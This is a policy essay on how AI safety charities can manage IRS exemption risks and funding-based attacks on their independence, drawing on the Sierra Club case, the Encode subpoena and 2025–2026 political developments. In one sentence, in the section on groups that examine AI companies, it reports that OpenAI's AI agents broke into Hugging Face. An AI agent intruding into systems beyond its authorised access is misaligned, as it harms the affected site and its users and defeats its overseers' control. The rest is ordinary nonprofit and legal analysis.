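In *Center on Corporate Responsibility, Inc. v. Shultz*, Judge Richey (1973) ruled for the Center that December. The government had failed to produce White House and IRS documents he had ordered it to hand over, so he penalized it by treating the claim of political interference as established. That is weaker than a finding based on full evidence, but Richey also held that the refusal of tax-exempt status was legally wrong even without interference.

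The Center had shared directors, staff and office space with its sister organisation. Richey found this acceptable because the two had registered separately and kept separate bank accounts. A six-week IRS audit suggested that the Center had contributed at most $89.16 to the sister organisation in the quarter at issue. But the Center had stopped operating in July, more than four months before it won. An AI safety charity in the same position would need good financial records and enough money to survive until the ruling.

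The third episode affected mostly conservatives. In 2013 the public learned that IRS staff had picked out applications for tax exemption by words such as "Tea Party" in the groups' names, and that some applicants had waited years for an answer. Republicans saw political bias in the delays. The Senate Finance Committee ran a two-year bipartisan investigation, and watchdog reports revealed that the IRS had flagged both conservative and progressive groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish*. Section 7217 was already in force, but it forbids requests from senior officials and does not stop IRS staff from choosing bad criteria themselves.

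### The position in late 2026

On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on political violence. In it he told the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt group directly or indirectly finances such violence, and to refer suspected groups to the Justice Department. In December 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to pursue tax crimes as part of the same campaign. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025) described a perceived shift from mainly civil examinations to mainly criminal investigations.

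On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that Bessent's aides were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking the tax-exempt status of left-wing nonprofits. Its three unnamed sources mentioned the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. According to Franey, the plan was part of a campaign against "bogus" charities and relied partly on the rule against a "substantial illegal purpose".

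On 2 September, Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock wrote to Bessent and the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano. They asked whether anyone covered by section 7217 had discussed particular groups with the IRS, and whether officials had tried to hurry decisions before the November elections (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The next day, two House Democrats introduced the PROOF Act, which would write into law protections for nonprofits under examination, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026).

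The administration says it aims to stop fraud and political violence. The Treasury said in April that it would change the annual return to stop groups from hiding abuse and extremist activity behind "complicated nonprofit arrangements". CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions* reports that officials have also considered making nonprofits disclose whether their leaders have convictions for certain financial or terrorism-related crimes, partly to inform donors. Bisignano told senators that the President's remarks about his opponents had "no influence" on the IRS. He also told a House committee that he was committed "100 percent" to avoiding political targeting, according to Doggett and Sewell (2026). The two House Democrats were still waiting for answers to questions they had sent him in April.

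In January 2026 every Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to supervise nonprofits more closely and to revoke exemptions where necessary. In September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the IRS to investigate alleged Chinese funding of opposition to AI data centres. They claimed that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups to campaign against American AI infrastructure (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Section 7217 does not apply to members of Congress, so the request was lawful.

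The government can also change the rules for a whole class of organisations. In September the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations that could end the tax exemption of schools that run programmes for minority groups. *Trump administration threatens tax-exempt status of thousands of schools* (Cohn, 2026) puts the number of these schools in the thousands. Section 7217 offers little protection against such a general rule.

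The strongest evidence that investigations had begun came on 17 November, when the New York Times described an internal IRS memo showing that the agency had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the campaign against left-wing groups. The pages its reporters saw did not name the groups or give the current status of the cases (Political Wire, *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026). IRS officials had also reviewed the finances of people who protested outside an immigration jail in Newark, and of organisations they suspected of paying for the protests (Walker, *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026).

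These reports give groups, particularly those on the left, reason to fear being investigated for their politics. They do not show that the groups under investigation obeyed the law, and none describes a completed revocation.

### AI safety groups and the IRS

None of these reports names an AI safety group as the subject of an IRS complaint or examination, but this is only weak reassurance, because the IRS must keep its examinations secret and complainants do not have to announce their complaints. The request by Smith and Moolenaar is not evidence that the IRS is looking at AI safety groups, because it concerns opposition to data centres, which is a different cause from supporting AI safety laws.

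AI safety groups can also file complaints with the IRS. In 2025 the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog, filed one about OpenAI, whose corporate structure includes a charity. A group that files a complaint should check its own returns first, since the company's lawyers are likely to read them.

Campaign intervention is the most serious risk for an AI safety charity, especially one with a sister organisation that supports candidates. Suppose a charity with a $2 million budget spends $3,000 on an email that calls one candidate the best choice for AI safety. If it had spent that money on lobbying under the 501(h) election, it would have used about 1% of its $250,000 limit. The law has no such allowance for campaign intervention, so the email alone breaks the rule.

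Weak records come second because they can make lawful work look unlawful. A properly restricted grant to a 501(c)(4) is hard to defend if nobody can find the agreement. Protect Democracy warns that the IRS can also treat inadequate records as an independent reason for revocation.

Excessive lobbying is the third-greatest danger for a charity that has made the 501(h) election and tracks its spending, because the charity can tell when it is nearing the limit and will ordinarily owe only a tax if it exceeds the limit once. For a charity that lobbies regularly without the election, excessive lobbying may be the greatest danger, as it was for the Sierra Club.

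Benefit to a private company is the least likely of the four to make a charity lose its status, but AI safety groups are more open to the accusation than most charities because some of their money comes from AI companies and their employees. A charity doesn't break the rule merely by publishing research that a company likes. The accusation would be harder to answer if the charity promoted a testing standard that only one company could meet while an executive of that company sat on the charity's board. The executive should take no part in such decisions, and the minutes should record who took part.

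After an examination, a charity can also lose its right to lobby while keeping its exemption. A charity that gets most of its money from a few people may fail the public support test, and the IRS can then reclassify it as a private foundation, which faces much tighter lobbying rules. A charity that relies on a few large donors should have its accountant check every year whether it passes the test.

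## Protecting a reputation when opponents attack the funding

A charity can satisfy the IRS and still lose the trust of donors and legislators, because opponents can attack its funding in newspapers, in court or online without accusing it of breaking any tax rule. The Sierra Club had more members after its fight with the IRS than before, but it had advantages in 1966 that AI safety groups only partly share.

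### Would the public take an AI safety group's side?

The club was defending a place the public already valued. The IRS acted openly and within a day, leading newspapers criticised the agency, and thousands of sympathetic readers could afford to join.

AI safety groups also have public opinion broadly behind them. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, want more regulation of AI, and only 12% want less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% held that view. A Harris poll in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

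This support is broad, but most people don't see AI as a top priority. In Navigator's October poll, 21% of people put AI among the five issues they most wanted the President and Congress to deal with. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation. People also want AI regulation for different reasons, whereas the Sierra Club only had to ask people to help save the Grand Canyon. When asked for their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranges from scams to a threat to humanity, while 35% chose the economy and 35% chose effects on society. Someone who worries about scams may not defend a group that campaigns about losing control of AI.

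Party loyalty could divide the response too. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, but only 29% of Republicans do. If a Republican administration moved against an AI safety charity, Democrats would probably be more willing to object.

Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside the government and the industry, while 21% chose AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) adds that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines. Independence is therefore probably the most valuable part of an AI safety group's reputation, and opponents who attack the group's funding are attacking that independence.

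A visible and sudden government act is less likely now than in 1966, because the IRS examines charities slowly and in confidence. A charity could create some of the same effect by publishing the IRS's letter. Officials have been openly hostile to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide where giving does the most good and many of whose followers work on AI safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. But a rude post takes nothing away from a group, so the group's supporters have no injury to protest.

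The press has been fairly sympathetic. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a thread that drew more than 173 million views, and that weeks of serious coverage of AI risk followed. However, critics can discredit favourable coverage in a way that the Sierra Club's opponents could not. They point out that funders of AI safety groups also support the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI, so they can cite a friendly article as further evidence of the funders' influence.

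Membership is the greatest weakness of AI safety groups. None of the main groups relies on membership dues, so a sympathetic stranger has no obvious way to become a lasting supporter. If the IRS challenged one of these charities, the charity would probably gain much sympathy but little money.

### Do a few funders stand behind the independent groups?

The best-documented version of this charge is the Washington Examiner's report on Encode and another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project. In early January 2026 the two groups hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and by mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 there. A Republican legislator introduced the bill they wanted on 15 January. The groups also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before Republicans introduced similar bills there.

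The money comes largely from left-leaning donors. Encode's founder said in 2023 that its main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project's leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor.

These facts are good evidence that the two groups work together but weaker evidence of anything improper, because allied groups often share lobbyists. Nebraska's legislature also convenes in January, when anyone with a bill would hire a lobbyist. Both groups replied that they work with legislators of both parties, and the sponsors in all three states were Republicans. Encode also names the main foundations that fund it on its website, so readers can judge its funding for themselves, but the Secure AI Project does not publish its donors.

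The charge matters more for groups that examine AI companies than for groups that lobby. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company called in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

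Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If that projection is roughly right, much of the new money for oversight of AI companies will come from people who got rich by owning shares in them.

### Do the groups serve Anthropic?

*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made this accusation in September. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, made it in more detail and called for a congressional investigation.

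Bass starts with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives. Bass says most of its portfolio is Anthropic stock, which was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass traces the funding of the Tarbell Center and of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to this money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed METR as an outside evaluator of the company's models, and Bass concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

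That conclusion goes too far even if all of Bass's figures are right. A foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from it, and cannot lawfully use those shares to enrich Moskovitz. But the shares do create a conflict of interest. If the holding is worth $7.7 billion, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would leave the foundation with $770 million less to give away. An evaluator that depends on the foundation therefore has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, even if it never does.

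Other gifts don't have to be traced through a foundation's portfolio. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave directly to Public First Action and that Amodei gave to a super PAC that favours regulation.

The strongest reply is that safety advocates have publicly opposed Anthropic when it mattered to the company. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic admitted that the wording on overriding state laws was imprecise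 and promised to rewrite it.

A month later, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known safety charities, signed a statement attacking the company. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. A group that took orders from Anthropic would be very unlikely to attack it just before a share sale.

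These examples do not clear every group. The Center for AI Safety's statement is not evidence about METR, and advocates can object to the details of a company's bill while wanting broadly the same kind of regulation. Each group that takes money linked to Anthropic needs its own record of independence, such as a published evaluation that the company disliked.

### Does effective altruism run a coordinated campaign?

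Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports critics' claims of a coordinated "doomerism" campaign and says Coefficient Giving is considering a $1 billion push on AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) goes further, describing a partisan class of experts who pretend to be neutral. Its evidence includes claims that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that one AI safety researcher once called for special censorship measures against Donald Trump.

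The critics are right that the movement leans left. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists were left-leaning, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men, and their average age was about 32. Opponents can easily present such people as an unrepresentative elite. A person's views on immigration have no bearing on whether an AI model is dangerous, but they can still put off a Republican senator.

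Opponents are also right that the groups coordinate. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that a colleague runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. But those allies range from conservative family groups to actors, and few are likely to be effective altruists. The coalition formed mainly to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and its members disagree about much else.

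Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to find out who was spreading the charges. He collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future. Some prominent critics had no known ties to the industry.

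Johnston's findings are useful but limited. He searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so he cannot say how many ordinary users agreed. He also leads a safety group. His evidence does not refute the charges, since a critic with a selfish motive can still be right about who paid for what. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

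That concession has become more important. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while AI safety PACs became a major source of election money. The Sierra Club could present itself as a small group facing the federal government, which will be harder for a movement that can match its opponents' election spending.

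The attacks do not appear to have reduced public concern about AI. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Coxon's resignation and warnings from AI companies' leaders came in the same weeks, so the rise doesn't show that the attacks backfired. These polls also measured opinions about AI, not trust in the groups that warn about it, and a voter can fear AI more while trusting those groups less.

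### The subpoena to Encode's general counsel

A clearer test of the backfire idea came in 2025, when OpenAI demanded documents from several of its critics. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting some of his arguments against the company's conversion to a for-profit business. It was also working to pass SB 53, California's AI safety bill.

One Tuesday that summer, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode separately. The blogger thezvi reproduces the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned links with Musk or with Meta, a competitor. One was for every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, and another was for all documents and communications about SB 53.

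OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoena a routine step in litigation. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode's brief. He described the demand for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers negotiate down, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He added that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that this one had phoned ahead. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, told The Decoder that the aim was to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

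OpenAI's question about Musk's money was fair. Calvin himself said that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about funders and Musk. He also said that Musk had never given Encode anything. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because it would have given OpenAI an advocacy group's private conversations with legislators while the bill was still pending. Calvin's lawyers objected and handed over none of his private communications. By his account, OpenAI never replied.

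Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to tell the full story, because he did not want to distract from the bill. His thread drew 6 million views. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. A judge had already said that the court was reconsidering how much OpenAI could demand.

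Encode therefore gained attention and some sympathy inside OpenAI. Revanur recalls that many people in the AI world first heard of the group this way, but she does not mention new members or a rise in gifts. Encode had moved away from volunteer organising by then, and foundations do not usually base grants on a popular thread. If one view in every 10,000 had led to a $25 gift, Encode would have raised $15,000, which is in the same range as the legal costs it avoided by finding lawyers who worked for free.

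The Midas Project, which also received a subpoena, did worse. Johnston was its only employee, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. When he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An AI safety group should buy this insurance and find a lawyer before it criticises a large company. It should also limit what it writes down about confidential sources, because Johnston's files included conversations with former OpenAI employees.

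Encode was more conciliatory after the subpoena than the Sierra Club was after the IRS's letter. Revanur issued a statement that criticised OpenAI's conduct but accepted that the company had reason to worry about collusion, and said it wanted to be a force for good. Her interviewer thought this looked like appeasement, but Revanur explained that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. OpenAI later backed an Illinois bill with compulsory outside audits, though she does not claim credit. Her choice made sense for a group that depends on access to negotiations, though a group that depends on thousands of angry members might have chosen differently.

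The subpoena helped Encode's reputation mainly because OpenAI asked for too much, and Kwon made this easier to see by publishing the full text. A group that receives an overbroad demand should, if its lawyer agrees, promptly publish the exact wording and answer any reasonable part in public. It should also have a page ready where sympathetic readers can join or make a small donation.

### Five ways to reduce the risk

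A group can do several things about its funding before anyone attacks it. The table shows how these steps would apply to a charity whose largest donor gives $1.2 million of its $2 million budget.

| Choice | Cost to the charity | What critics could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Publish donors and amounts | Some donors may leave, and opponents get a list to research | The donors share a political motive |
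| Cap each donor at 25% of income | It must raise another $700,000 from other donors, or shrink to about $1.07 million | Several donors got rich from the same company |
| Refuse money from AI companies | It loses whatever the companies would have given | A foundation that funds it owns their shares |
| Build a membership | It needs about 5,600 members paying $90 a year to cover a quarter of the budget, plus staff to look after them | Large donors still pay for the rest |
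| Use separate names for separate arms | It has more to explain to supporters and reporters | The names hide who is in charge |

Publishing donors gives critics less reason to allege secrecy, but they can still attack a group over who its donors are. The Examiner could criticise Encode for whom its funders support, and the Secure AI Project for keeping its donors private. Kwon also cited Encode's incomplete disclosure as a reason for suspicion. Full disclosure would have removed that reason, though OpenAI might have sent the subpoena anyway.

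Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP did not have to give Alabama its membership list, because members had been threatened and had lost jobs after being exposed. Someone who works at an AI company and gives to one of its critics may also fear losing her job. The charity could publish every gift above a threshold such as $10,000 and keep smaller donors private. That would cover nearly all the money that critics care about. The charity should tell donors about the policy before they give.

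A cap on any one donor's share is the most expensive choice for a small group. If the charity, which gets 60% of its budget from its largest donor, adopted a 25% cap immediately and found no new donors, it would lose almost half its budget. It could instead announce a target, such as reducing that donor's share to 40% in three years. It should count a couple's personal gifts and their foundation's grants as coming from one donor, because otherwise the couple could exceed the cap by splitting their donations.

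Refusing company money is easier to explain, and Encode and ARI already do it. But a group that adopts this rule has to define whose money counts as company money. A ban on corporate gifts still allows a chief executive to give personally. A wider ban might cover executives but not ordinary employees, former employees with shares, or foundations such as Good Ventures. If Berger's projection is right, a ban covering all of these donors would exclude much of the new money in American philanthropy.

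A group that evaluates AI models needs the strictest funding rules, because its findings are of little use if people suspect a company paid for them. It should refuse gifts from any company it evaluates and publish which of its funders own shares in that company. A lobbying group can reasonably be less strict if it discloses its funding, since people expect it to have an agenda.

Members are the best protection in the long run, because an opponent cannot plausibly describe thousands of small donors as one billionaire's front, but they are slow to recruit. Revanur, who gave up on a volunteer network, worried about claiming to speak for "the people" when opinions on AI are so varied. Paying members would let a group make a narrower and more honest claim, since it could say exactly how many people support it.

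For most AI safety charities, disclosure is the best policy to start with. It costs much less than a strict cap and can begin at once, and without it outsiders will find it hard to believe that a charity follows its other policies.

### When separate names look like concealment

Suppose a charity called the AI Testing Institute has a sister 501(c)(4) called Voters for Safe AI, which runs an advertisement praising a Senate candidate. Because the names differ, viewers are less likely to think the charity endorsed her. If an examiner asks, the charity can show that the two organisations have separate names, charters and accounts.

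Suppose a reporter finds that the two share a director and an office, and that the Institute gave Voters for Safe AI $600,000 for public education. This may all be lawful, but if neither group's website mentions the other, readers will reasonably suspect them of hiding something. The director will then have to explain the law of affiliated organisations to people who have already made up their minds.

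Encode and the Secure AI Project have faced a version of this problem. They campaigned for the Tennessee bill through a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although the Examiner reports that they are based in Washington, D.C., and San Francisco. The group's name suggests that local people started it. An opponent who discovers otherwise can talk about outsiders instead of the bill, even though many Tennesseans may well support it and a poll the campaign promoted found that most did.

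Election committees carry the same risk. A viewer of an advertisement from Public First's Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, would have to look further to learn that the same network supports Democrats. Some of the committee's donors may feel misled when they find out.

AI safety groups should be especially careful because industries have funded groups with neutral names. Public Interest Watch, for example, got nearly all its money from ExxonMobil in the year before its attack on Greenpeace led to an audit.

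A shared name avoids the suspicion, because anyone can see that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety. But the charity will also share the blame for anything its sister organisation does, and a candidate's opponents may come to see the charity's research as partisan.

A group that prefers different names can reduce the suspicion by stating the connection openly. Tax law requires the organisations to keep their money and records apart, but it allows them to disclose that they are related. Each website should name the other organisation, list the directors they share and report any grants between them. A local campaign should put "a project of" and the parent organisation's name on its home page and leaflets. Before launching, the group could ask an outsider to work out, from the websites alone, who runs and funds each organisation.
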